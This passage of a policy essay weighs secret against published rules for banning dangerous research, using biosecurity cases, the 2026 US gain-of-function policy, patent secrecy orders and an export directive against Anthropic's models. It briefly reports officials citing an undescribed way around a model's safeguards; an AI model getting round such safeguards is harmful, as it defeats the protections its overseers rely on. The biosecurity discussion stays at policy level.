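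The calculation shows how such avoidance would arise, but not how common it is. Real scientists might ignore a 1% risk, or avoid the whole field after hearing of one colleague's arrest. Economists have studied the effect of secrecy orders on patents, but an inventor who receives such an order knows what it covers.

Mistakes are also harder to correct when few people can check them. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H, and said that existing antitoxins did not work against it. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because nobody yet had a treatment. As Lewis and colleagues point out, the decision also limited the number of groups able to develop one. Other laboratories later received samples of the bacterium that makes the toxin. In a reassessment that appeared in print in 2016, they reported that the toxin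 was more like the known types than its discoverers had claimed, and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

Lewis and colleagues think that wider disclosure might have done more good than harm here, since even the worst case looked more like a new terror weapon than a global catastrophe. But the case supports independent checking more strongly than it supports publishing everything. Other laboratories found the error once they had samples, even though the original papers never included the sequence. They knew there was a claim to test because the discoverers had announced it. If an enforcer had put the toxin on a secret list because of the first results, no other laboratory would have known to ask for a sample, and the ban could have outlasted the reason for it.

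The main danger to the public is that the people who decide what is secret may have something to hide. The secret decrees of Russia's Defence Ministry covered accidents on the navy's own submarines, and the City Court pointed out that the law forbade officials to classify accidents that endangered citizens' health. An enforcer could misuse a secret list of banned research in the same way, for example by adding an entry to stop a study that would expose its own failures. Outsiders would not be told why the study had stopped.

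Lewis and colleagues cite research showing that secrecy can also impair the response to an emergency, and they warn that it makes well-meaning people less able to deal with threats from others. They add that censorship may merely lead people to do worrying research in secret. The enforcer would then be unable to monitor the work it is most concerned about.

### Can an enforcer withhold details without hiding the rule?

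Defenders of secrecy can answer that most of these harms come from hiding the rule itself, and that an enforcer can publish the rule while hiding how it detects violations. The American government took this position in Gilmore's case, where Clement and colleagues argued that the law was public because anyone could read that it was a crime to hijack an aircraft or carry a concealed weapon on board. They described the identification requirement as only a way to detect people who broke that law. They reasoned that the public's right to know that drug trafficking is illegal does not include a right to see the profile police use to spot traffickers.

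This distinction is sound, and the EU regulation in Heinrich's case made a similar one by allowing secret tests for screening equipment. A passenger can leave his knife at home without knowing how sensitive the scanner is. Similarly, an enforcer can hide how it monitors purchases of laboratory equipment and still give honest scientists fair notice.

But the distinction did not fit Gilmore well. He could obey every law that Clement and colleagues cited and still not be allowed to fly. The Ninth Circuit found, in order to establish its jurisdiction, that the directive "imposes an obligation" on passengers to show identification or undergo the search. Gilmore knew about the obligation by then, which may be enough to justify the ruling, but the obligation was still part of the rule.

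An enforcer has withheld part of a rule if somebody who knows only the public text, and is trying to obey it, could still break the rule because of something the enforcer keeps secret. Suppose a public rule forbids experiments that make a pathogen "substantially" more dangerous, and the enforcer has a secret threshold for what counts as substantial. Laboratories far from the threshold have fair notice, but those close to it do not. The same was true of a passenger who wondered whether a tennis racquet was an instrument "similar" to a baseball club.

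An enforcer can pass the test by banning a broad category in public and keeping secret only the criteria for exceptions, so that anyone who obeys the public rule is safe. This gives researchers fair notice but doesn't make the enforcer accountable, because outsiders can't tell whether it grants exceptions on scientific grounds or as favours.

Withholding the reasons for a ban is a harder case. A scientist can often obey a clear entry without knowing why it is there. But if she has found a method nobody had considered, the entry's purpose may be her only guide to whether the ban covers it. She also cannot point out mistakes in the reasons if she hasn't seen them.

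### Does irreversible harm justify weaker notice?

Defenders of secrecy can also argue that preventing a catastrophe matters more than giving fair notice. No court can undo an epidemic the way it can overturn a passenger's wrongful flight ban. They would say that when publishing an entry might start an epidemic, keeping it secret is justified even if that ruins a few research careers.

Fuller's allowance for emergencies gives this argument some support, but the Manhattan Project ended with the war, whereas a list of banned research may have no end date. When harm can't be undone, it is also more important that people obey the rule the first time. Punishment after an epidemic comes too late to prevent it. Fear of punishment can't deter scientists from an experiment they don't know is banned, so the enforcer has to find every laboratory itself.

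The 40 laboratories discussed earlier might try a dangerous experiment without realising the danger. If inspectors working from a secret entry reach 80% of them in time, eight carry on. A specific published entry prevented 90% of accidents in the earlier example, so here 36 laboratories would keep away on their own. If inspectors reach 80% of the other four, an average of 0.8 laboratories carry on. The secret entry also requires 32 interventions, each of which gives a laboratory's staff a strong hint about what the enforcer fears.

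These figures do not account for attackers, who are the reason for secrecy. It may still be right to keep the entry secret if publishing it is likely enough to prompt an attack and the enforcer cannot warn the laboratories privately. But this justifies only stopping the work, not punishing a scientist for breaking a rule she could not have known. Such punishment does nothing to prevent the harm, and the Russian judges refused to allow it. The Ninth Circuit likewise accepted an unpublished rule partly because Gilmore faced no penalty for refusing to comply.

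Heinrich's case seems to rule out even this compromise, since the judges refused to let officials enforce the secret annex for a short time. But their refusal put passengers at little risk, because the published regulation still required national authorities to keep dangerous articles off aircraft. An enforcer can create a similar safeguard by publishing a general power to halt dangerous research. It can then order a laboratory to stop without publishing the specific entry, compensate the staff for lost work, and punish only those who continue after receiving the order. Scientists would at least know before starting that they might be ordered to stop.

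## Choosing how specific the published rule should be

A general power to halt dangerous research works only on research that inspectors find. If the enforcer wants scientists to avoid a hazard on their own, it has to describe the hazard to them, and everyone else can read the description too.

The published rule can name a particular virus or technique. It can name outcomes that no experiment may produce, such as a disease that resists every drug. Or it can set a general standard, such as a ban on research that endangers the public, and leave scientists to judge which research it covers.

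### One ban in four wordings

Imagine a country that lives by dyeing cloth. Its enforcer discovers that cornflower dye, fermented with baker's yeast, leaves a stain that spreads from one garment to the next in the wash. Nobody else knows this, and the enforcer would like to keep it from pranksters. Dyers in the country have 500 dyes and 200 ways of treating them, so there are 100,000 combinations that somebody might try. The enforcer drafts four versions of a ban:

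1. No one may do research that could seriously damage the nation's clothes.
2. No one may make a stain that spreads from one garment to another.
3. No one may experiment with cornflower dye.
4. No one may ferment cornflower dye with baker's yeast.

| Wording | What a prankster learns | Combinations left to try | What an honest dyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Clothes are at risk somehow | 100,000, with no idea what to look for | Almost nothing |
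| Outcome | A spreading stain may be possible | 100,000 | What she must not aim for |
| Named item | Something is wrong with cornflower dye | 200 | To avoid the dye, including 199 harmless treatments |
| Named experiment | Nearly everything | 1 | Exactly what to avoid |

The outcome wording leaves a prankster with as much searching to do as the general standard, but it also tells him what result to look for and that experts take it seriously. It may also fail to warn honest dyers. A dyer who ferments cornflower dye to get a deeper blue isn't trying to make a spreading stain, so she may make one by accident, whereas a rule that named the dye would have stopped her. But if a chemist later gets the same stain from poppies, the outcome wording already covers it, unlike the two narrower wordings.

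Separate entries can also reveal more together than each does alone. If the enforcer publishes the outcome this year and the ban on cornflower dye three years later, a prankster who reads both knows the goal and has only 200 treatments to test. The enforcer therefore has to check each new entry against everything it has already published.

A list of permitted work carries the same risk only if it is nearly complete. If the enforcer declares 499 dyes safe, anyone can spot the missing one. If it declares only 100 safe, dyers can use those freely, and a prankster still has 80,000 combinations to try.

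### Named items

The best-known list of named items in biology is the US select agent list, which contains several dozen viruses, bacteria and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola. Congress ordered health officials to draw it up in 1996. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required laboratories to register before keeping anything on the list. It works as a licensing system, so registered laboratories may study the listed items, but unregistered possession is a crime.

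A list like this is easy to apply, because a safety officer can compare it with the contents of the freezer. It also reveals little, since nearly every name on it had long been in medical textbooks. The same format would reveal far more if the enforcer used it for a hazard few people had thought of, as with the cornflower dye.

Lists that name specific organisms go out of date. SARS caused an international epidemic in 2003, but US officials did not add the virus responsible to the select agent list until 2012. Scientists can also alter a listed organism, or combine parts of several, until it is unclear whether the name still applies.

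In 2010 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, a report on whether officials could define the agents by their genetic sequences instead. The report concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous, and that this would remain so for the foreseeable future. It described a more modest system as feasible, in which officials would compare a new sequence with those of known organisms to decide whether it belonged to a listed agent. This would help companies that make DNA to order by clarifying what the existing list covers, but the list would still miss dangerous organisms unlike anything on it.

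Biologists can predict much more from sequences now than they could in 2010, so the pessimism about prediction may be out of date. If it is, the enforcer could publish a table showing which sequences make an organism dangerous. This would give researchers a very clear rule, but it would also be something close to a recipe for attackers.

Listing an organism also affects the people who study it. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) measured this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the new laws, using an unlisted bacterium as a control. The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, and more institutions worked together. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen with the unlisted bacterium. Some of the anthrax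 researchers also collaborated less with foreign colleagues. The largest change was that each paper required two to five times as much US grant money as before.

The growth does not prove that listing is harmless, because the government was also spending heavily on defence against bioterrorism at the time. That spending may also explain part of the higher cost, since new laboratories take years to produce papers. An enforcer that bans research will not be paying scientists to do it, so it should expect the departures without the growth.

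### Named outcomes

In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed that experts review seven kinds of experiment, whichever organism they involved. These were experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, let it infect new hosts, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon.

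A state weapons programme would learn almost nothing from this list, because it would have started with these aims. An amateur might learn a little more, but would still not know which experiment would succeed. The US government was also still using most of the list 22 years later.

A rule based on outcomes is harder for researchers to apply, because they have to predict the result of an experiment they have not done. US officials at first made this easier by combining outcomes with a list. Under an earlier policy, as NIH (the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research) describes it, institutions had to review a project if it involved any of 15 named agents and toxins. They then asked whether they could expect the project to produce one of several specified effects. A laboratory that worked with none of the 15 did not have to make that prediction.

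In 2024 the government issued a replacement covering many more agents and experiments. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of federal policy in this field, gave it an A minus and told the *New York Times* that it was in many ways clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists. Participants, who would have to apply the policy, supported its aims but called its language "nebulous". One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this", and another feared that two institutions would read the same rules in opposite ways. Participants asked for tighter definitions and practical examples.

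Gillum and colleagues invited the participants through professional networks and recorded their opinions, so the workshop can't show how often institutions would have disagreed in practice. Nobody will find out, because President Trump rescinded the policy by executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before it was to take effect. But the workshop suggests that an expert on pandemics and a university safety officer can disagree about whether the same document is clear.

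### The American policy of July 2026

The order led to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. The government describes it as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The select agent rules remain in force, but the new policy has no list of organisms of its own. It bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by two conditions.

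First, the research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resist useful drugs or other protection, or helping it escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
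7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research must be such that it "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

The second condition, rather than the list of seven outcomes, decides most cases. The government counts as a biological agent any microbe that can harm a living thing or spoil food, which includes bread mould. A scientist who alters a fungus so that it kills a wider range of crop pests has changed which hosts it infects, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the government may fund her then depends on how bad the consequences could be. The government sets the threshold at substantial harm to areas such as public health, farming, the economy or national security. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but it gives no numbers. It also tells readers to weigh the possible benefit of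 a vaccine or drug against the harm, so two scientists who agree on every fact about an experiment could still disagree about whether it is banned.

The new rule combines a general standard with a list of outcomes. Earlier officials had used similar outcomes to decide which work on a few named organisms needed review. The new list applies to nearly every microbe, and work that meets both parts of the rule loses federal funding.

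If a project might produce one of the outcomes but the scientist thinks the ban won't apply, she can declare it "potential" dangerous research, and a federal board then reviews it. The government counts an outcome as potential if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It gives no such definition of the "substantial risk" that triggers the ban.

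**Mirror organisms** appear only in a footnote, under which making an agent more harmful "includes creation of mirror organisms". The government doesn't explain what they are or why it is worried about them. Naming them reveals almost nothing new, because scientists had publicly warned about them in December 2024. The footnote is useful because most of the outcomes describe changes to an existing agent, so a team building a new kind of cell from scratch could reasonably think it wasn't making anything more harmful. A rule based on outcomes covers new ways of producing familiar dangers, but officials may still have to name an unfamiliar danger to be sure the rule includes it.

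**An information hazard** can count as a significant negative consequence. If an experiment has a substantial risk of one of the seven outcomes, the government can therefore refuse to fund it because of what other people would learn from the result, even if the laboratory is perfectly secure. The government doesn't define "information hazard", so the scientist has to estimate what a stranger could do with her findings. Specialists disagreed about what strangers could do with the findings in the bird flu papers.

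The policy is also inconsistent about information. It does not prohibit purely computational projects, even those that design new forms of biological agents, unless they involve a foreign entity of concern. These projects produce only information, so nearly all of their danger is information hazard.

**The list of foreign entities of concern** covers countries, institutions and individuals. Federal agencies may not fund life sciences research in a listed country, or research abroad by a listed institution or person. Four senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, must "establish, maintain, and publish, as appropriate" the list. The wording seems to let them keep some or all of it secret. If they do, a scientist could spend a year planning a project with a foreign laboratory before learning that no federal agency may fund it.

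### What a wrong answer costs

Before applying for federal money, scientists must state in writing whether their research meets the definitions. The review board may randomly audit up to 25% of negative statements a year. For a violation, the government can revoke current funding and bar the scientist or the institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years. It may also treat one employee's violation as the institution's own.

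The policy provides for these penalties when a scientist lies, and also when she fails "to recognize and report" dangerous research that she did not anticipate. She could therefore be penalized for misjudging what her experiment might do or for misunderstanding the rule.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a scientist makes four negative statements a year for ten years, and auditors check a quarter of them, or ten. If honest people and auditors disagree in 2% of cases, she can expect 0.2 adverse findings. If each finding brings the maximum penalty of five years' ineligibility, she can expect to lose one year of eligibility over the decade, even if she is always honest. If clearer wording reduced disagreement to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to three months.

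The board might well impose lighter penalties for honest mistakes, in which case these figures are too high. But the policy does not commit it to doing so. The example also leaves out the institution, which has reason to be stricter than its scientists because one mistake could threaten all of its life sciences funding.

Audits could also help with the vagueness. If the board published how often it disagreed with the statements it checked, scientists would know how unclear the rule was, and attackers would learn nothing about any particular experiment. The board could also find out which of the seven outcomes caused most of the disagreement and rewrite those first.

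### The tuberculosis suspensions

Federal officials had already used nearly the same seven outcomes in the executive order of May 2025. The NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), a notice of 18 June, stated that the agency would suspend projects that met the order's definition or, in some foreign cases, end them. Grant holders had until 30 June to find and report any projects that the agency had missed. The agency accepted no requests for exceptions.

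In July the agency suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), an American organisation that campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. Officials had flagged 12 of those under the outcome that covers making a microbe resist useful drugs or escape detection. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some were meant to weaken the bacterium.

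The disagreement is partly about the word "conferring". The outcome covers research that confers resistance, and Treatment Action Group argues that these projects studied resistance that already existed. An official could answer that scientists sometimes have to produce a resistant strain to learn which gene is responsible, and that this confers resistance, whatever the purpose. The official might be right about some of the projects on a literal reading, but would still have to show that those projects could seriously harm society. That is harder to believe when the disease already infects people in every US state.

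The agency's experts had disagreed with its leadership. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Matthew Memoli, the deputy director, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that reviewers had considered safe. He also flagged 172 other awards for possible suspension, according to a letter obtained by *Science*. The group represents people who want the research to continue, but it relies here on reporting by others. The wording could have been unclear, or a senior official could have ignored clear wording. Either way, a loosely worded rule makes it easier for an official to overrule his experts, because nobody can point to the words he has broken.

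The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to the agency's director on behalf of 40 organisations that it was "alarmed" by the suspensions. A year later, the government had broadened the definition from research that sought or achieved one of the outcomes to include research with a substantial risk of achieving one. The sixth outcome, which had covered only human populations, now also covers animals and plants. Even specialists can miss such changes. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of biology societies, still described the sixth outcome as applying only to people.

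### Complaints, and the missing guidance

Scientists object mainly to the breadth of the 2026 policy. ASM (2026) complained that it "broadly defines several categories of research" that the country needs to fight infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said the government should spend money on safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research into detecting, preventing and treating illness.

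A rule can be too broad or too vague, and an enforcer would correct these faults differently. A ban on all work with influenza would be very broad but clear. Scientists would know what it covered and could argue about whether it was justified. A vague rule also deters people from work that the enforcer never meant to ban. Lawfare's *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations*, an article about an earlier federal proposal, predicted that unclear rules would make scientists and their institutions avoid too wide a range of research. The prediction is plausible, but no one seems to have measured how much lawful work American scientists have abandoned because of the new definitions.

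Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but other experts complained that its language was vague enough to cover studies with low risks and high benefits.

The government left much of the detail for later guidance. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. Another gives the heads of departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027. In its news item announcing the policy, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised guidance within the 120 days. No agency appears to have published any by early December.

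The delay matters most to scientists whose work has already stopped. The NIH stated in its 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that flagged projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The government also has to set up the review board before any of these projects can restart. Some teams may therefore have waited well over a year to learn what a published definition means.

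Good guidance could make a vague rule much clearer without revealing anything dangerous. For example, officials could describe ten ordinary tuberculosis projects and explain which they would fund. An attacker would gain very little from the answers, because the projects use familiar methods on a well-known disease. Vagueness protects the public only where a clearer rule would reveal something new, and elsewhere it just burdens researchers.

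### Can officials have rules of their own?

However, an enforcer may prefer to give detailed guidance only to its own officials. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen developed a distinction he traced to Jeremy Bentham, between conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, and decision rules, which tell officials what to do about that behaviour. For example, "do not steal" is a conduct rule, and "punish thieves" is the matching decision rule.

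Rules for the public and rules for officials are usually hard to separate, because people work out how to behave from what officials do. Dan-Cohen imagined a society in which the public lives in one soundproof room and officials in another, so each group hears only the rules meant for it and the two sets of rules can differ. He called this acoustic separation.

Duress shows why a legislator might want acoustic separation. Most legal systems excuse some crimes that people commit under a serious threat. If everyone knows about the excuse, some will give in to threats they could have resisted. With acoustic separation, the public would hear only that the crime is forbidden, but judges would still know to excuse people who had no real choice. No real society separates the two audiences completely, but Dan-Cohen argued that criminal law sometimes does so partially, for instance because few people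 know the details of legal defences.

An enforcer could use the same idea to defend withholding detail. It would publish a broad conduct rule, such as a ban on making any pathogen easier to spread, and give its officials a secret decision rule listing the experiments it actually wants to stop. Officials would enforce the ban only against those experiments.

This works only if the secret rule is more lenient than the public one. The person who acted under duress benefits from a rule he never heard of, but a secret threshold harms a scientist if inspectors punish her under it after she tried to obey the public text. The distinction can therefore justify secret exceptions and enforcement priorities, but not secret prohibitions. The earlier test, whether someone who obeys the public text could still break the rule, leads to the same result.

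The American list of foreign entities fails this test if officials keep it secret and punish people under it. A secret list is easier to defend if they use it only to turn down applications. Agencies check the names and affiliations of key personnel before awarding money, so a scientist with a listed partner would have her application rejected but would not have broken any rule.

One weakness of even a lenient secret rule is that it would be hard to keep secret from researchers. Under the 2026 policy, a university that proposes potentially dangerous work must set up a review panel of at least five people with relevant expertise. Most will probably be scientists who work near the applicants. If the government told them its secret priorities, they could hardly forget them when planning their own experiments, and their colleagues could guess a good deal from which projects they approved.

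The other weakness is that scientists who obey the public rule give up harmless work unnecessarily. In Dan-Cohen's example, people don't need to know about the excuse, because the legislator wants them all to avoid the crime anyway. But a deliberately broad research ban covers some work that the enforcer does not want to stop. If US officials had secretly decided that tuberculosis research was acceptable, a laboratory that stopped its work to comply with the published definition would have lost just as much as it would without the exception. Secret exceptions reduce this loss only if the enforcer tells the laboratories that qualify for them.

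## Giving the details privately to those who need them

An enforcer that keeps part of a rule secret still needs some people to obey that part, so it must tell those people privately. American export officials already write to individual companies about restrictions that nobody else has seen. The US Patent Office orders inventors to keep their inventions secret, and a biosecurity organisation gives hazardous data to scientists it has vetted.

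### A letter to one exporter

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to export. It can also write to one company and require a licence for something that is not on the list. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter, because the requirement applies once the Bureau has informed the company.

One rule that allows such letters is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Officials must first find an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. They can announce the licence requirement publicly or tell only the exporter. Under a related Bureau rule, even a shipment already on its way must stop. The exporter can apply for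 a licence, but it must disclose everything it knows about the military use or user, and officials start from a presumption of refusal.

The rule doesn't forbid the exporter from talking about the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government does not publish these letters itself, but they often precede broader public restrictions. In August 2022, for example, the chip designer Nvidia told investors about such a letter within days of receiving it, and in October the government published general rules on advanced chips.

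The AI company Anthropic received a letter of this kind on 12 June 2026. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

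The government told Anthropic what to stop but not much about why. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had told the company only orally about a possible way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that other companies' models could already do what the technique had made Fable do. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders could not check its account because the government had not released its evidence.

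Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (The Straits Times) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion LegalTech, a customer that had lost access to Fable and had less to bargain with, asked a federal court to cancel the order, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

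The notice stayed private for only a few hours. A company ordered to cancel one shipment of machinery can do so quietly, but Anthropic could not withdraw a product from all its customers without explaining why. Its explanation publicly revealed roughly what officials were worried about. An enforcer would face the same problem if it privately ordered a large, well-known laboratory to close.

### Secrecy orders on patents

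Inventors who want a US patent have to describe their invention in detail, and the Patent Office normally publishes the description. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can block publication when it would harm national security.

Patent officials show sensitive applications to defence and other agencies. If the head of an interested agency thinks disclosure would be harmful, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The patent office does not publish the application or grant the patent while the order lasts.

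The inventor already knows the invention, so the order tells him mainly that the government considers it sensitive. He doesn't learn what else the government is hiding. The Federation of American Scientists (2018), which tracks government secrecy, noted that officials had not released their current criteria, so outsiders didn't know the scope of the system. Under a 1971 version that later became public, examiners were to flag solar panels more than 20% efficient.

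What an inventor may disclose depends on the secrecy order. The strictest general form forbids him to tell anyone who didn't already know of the invention, unless the Commissioner for Patents agrees in writing. A milder form lets him share it with anyone allowed to receive it under export law. If he deliberately breaks an order, he can lose his right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. He can ask the government to lift the order, and appeal if it refuses.

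He also has a right to compensation. Examiners continue to assess the application, and once they tell him that it would otherwise qualify for a patent, he can claim from the agency that asked for secrecy for the damage done by the order and the government's use of the invention. If he and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and he can sue for the rest. But he has to prove his loss, which is hard when he never had the chance to sell the invention.

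A secrecy order lasts for one year, and the government can renew it a year at a time, as PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms* explains. Renewal is close to automatic. Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that 6,155 orders were in force at the start of October 2023. Over the next twelve months, officials lifted 40, less than 1% of that number, and imposed 356, nearly three times as many as the year before. That left 6,471 in force at the end of September 2024. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a slightly higher, unofficial figure of 6,543 for 2025.

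Even a strict secrecy order lets the inventor keep working on the invention alone. A research ban takes away more, so its enforcer has at least as strong a reason to pay compensation. The amount would also be harder to set, because a patent application describes a finished invention, whereas a scientist who has to stop in the first year of a project can't show what she would have found.

### What the wartime orders did

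The best evidence on how secrecy orders affect later work comes from the Second World War. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the Patent Office had ordered inventors to keep secret. The applications were concentrated in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could follow what happened to the inventions afterwards.

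He compared firms' patenting in the technical classes where they had received orders with their patenting in other classes. The firms moved away from the affected classes, and the change lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. The orders also made inventions harder to turn into products, and other inventors built on them less. However, secrecy does seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

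Officials did not choose these applications at random. They presumably picked the more important inventions, which others would normally have built on more often, so the true loss may have been larger than it looked. But demand for military technology fell after the war, and some of these fields might have slowed down anyway. Comparing inventions within the same technical class helps with both problems but cannot remove them.

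Less follow-on invention is what an enforcer wants if it has correctly identified a dangerous direction. But if the entry is a mistake, useful work is lost, and the firms' behaviour after 1945 suggests that researchers won't return quickly once the notice is lifted. The apparent success in keeping secrets is encouraging, but scientists under a permanent ban might be less patient than wartime inventors, most of whom had a patriotic reason to keep quiet and could expect the orders to end with the war.

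### Hazardous data on request

Scientists can also publish a result and release its dangerous details only to approved applicants. The US advisory board that objected to the bird flu papers in 2011 had hoped the government could give the missing details to people who needed them, but officials did not have a system ready when the board reversed its position.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), published in *Science*, describes weaknesses in the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. The paper is public, but the researchers arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation, to control access to the sensitive data and code.

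A scientist who wants the details tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she plans to do. Biosecurity experts then decide whether she is a genuine researcher with a relevant purpose. The material is divided into several tiers by hazard, so she may get a summary without the full data, or the data without the software. Before receiving anything, she signs an agreement on how she will use it and what she will keep confidential.

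If IBBIS turns her down, she can presumably do little except revise her request, since no law entitles her to the data. But the arrangement allows material to be released once it is no longer hazardous, and lets another organisation take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft, where several of the paper's authors work, gave IBBIS money to keep the system going.

An enforcer could use the same method for withheld detail, publishing a broad category and letting scientists whose work is close to it apply to see the specific entry. This is a less useful warning than a letter, because scientists have to know to ask. The system is also too new to show how well experts can tell an honest applicant from a patient attacker with a university post.

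### Laboratories the enforcer doesn't know

The Patent Office can easily find the people it needs to notify because they send it their inventions. Of the 132 new secrecy orders it imposed in 2017, 39 went to private inventors whose work the government had no property interest in, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But it can't send an order to a company that keeps its invention a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

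An enforcer that bans research is worse off, because scientists don't normally report experiments they haven't yet thought of doing. Grant records and publications won't help it find a hobbyist or a virologist who changed topics last month. If it knows of only 32 of the 40 laboratories in the earlier example, the other eight will carry on without a warning.

The usual remedy is to get people to come forward. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* describes a proposal for an independent American biosecurity authority that would contact laboratories, give them technical help and let them report incidents without punishment. A proposed treaty on AI includes a duty to keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to what is banned. Scientists are more likely to talk to such a body if it has helped them before and if they won't lose their grant for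 admitting to a worrying plan.

A public rule also reaches people the enforcer fails to identify. The export rule used against Anthropic includes a published prohibition that applies to anyone who knows an item is going to military intelligence in the named countries. Companies must obey that prohibition even if they never get a letter, and the letters only add cases that companies might not have recognised. An enforcer could likewise publish a vague category and send the specific entry to the laboratories it can identify. But even a vague category may attract attackers, and if the enforcer publishes nothing for that reason, this remedy is unavailable.

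### Confirming that the idea matters

Many researchers with an idea that might be dangerous assume it probably wouldn't work. If an official then tells one of them to drop it, she has good reason to think it might work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 researchers each have such an idea and 50 of the ideas would work. The enforcer sends notices to 45 of the researchers whose ideas would work and, by mistake, to 10 of the other 950. Before the notices go out, each researcher should give her idea a 5% chance of working. A researcher who gets a notice should raise that to 45 out of 55, or 82%, and might learn more from it than from months in the laboratory.

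The enforcer could hide this by sending more notices. If it also wrote about another 275 harmless ideas, there would be 330 notices, and a recipient should put the chance at only 45 out of 330, or 14%. But 275 more people would then give up harmless work, which is a lot of lost work to hide 45 good guesses. This could make sense if recipients had to do very little, such as telephone before starting, but it would be hard to defend if they had to shut their laboratories.

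A less detailed notice is often enough. An official can tell a laboratory not to combine two techniques without saying what would happen if it did. He can also name a broader set of experiments than the ones that worry him, which gives the staff less to infer and only requires them to give up the other experiments in the set. The American officials who wrote to Anthropic also left their reasons out of their letter, but the company could not correct a problem that it could only guess at. A laboratory needs less explanation to avoid an experiment than to make a product safe.

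A patent secrecy order carries less risk of spreading a dangerous idea, because the inventor has already written down how the invention works. Private notice is therefore safest when it goes to people who have already had the idea and riskiest when it goes to people who only work in related areas.

### Leaks

Anyone who receives a private notice may repeat it, and the danger rises quickly with the number of recipients. In the earlier example, where attacks were ten times as harmful as accidents, publishing the specific entry was worthwhile only if each of the five capable groups had less than a 1.8% chance of attempting an attack as a result.

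Suppose the enforcer instead writes to the 32 laboratories it knows about, and the notice prevents 90% of their accidents. There would be 0.0144 fewer accidents. If one person in each laboratory reads the notice and each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%. If a leak would be as bad as publication, private notice is worthwhile as long as the entry would give each group less than about a 5% chance of attempting an attack, so it is a clear improvement on publishing.

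If five people in each laboratory read the notice, there are 160 possible leakers, and the chance of a leak rises to 80%. The threshold falls to 1.8% again, so private notice takes the enforcer a lot of work and does no better than publishing the entry.

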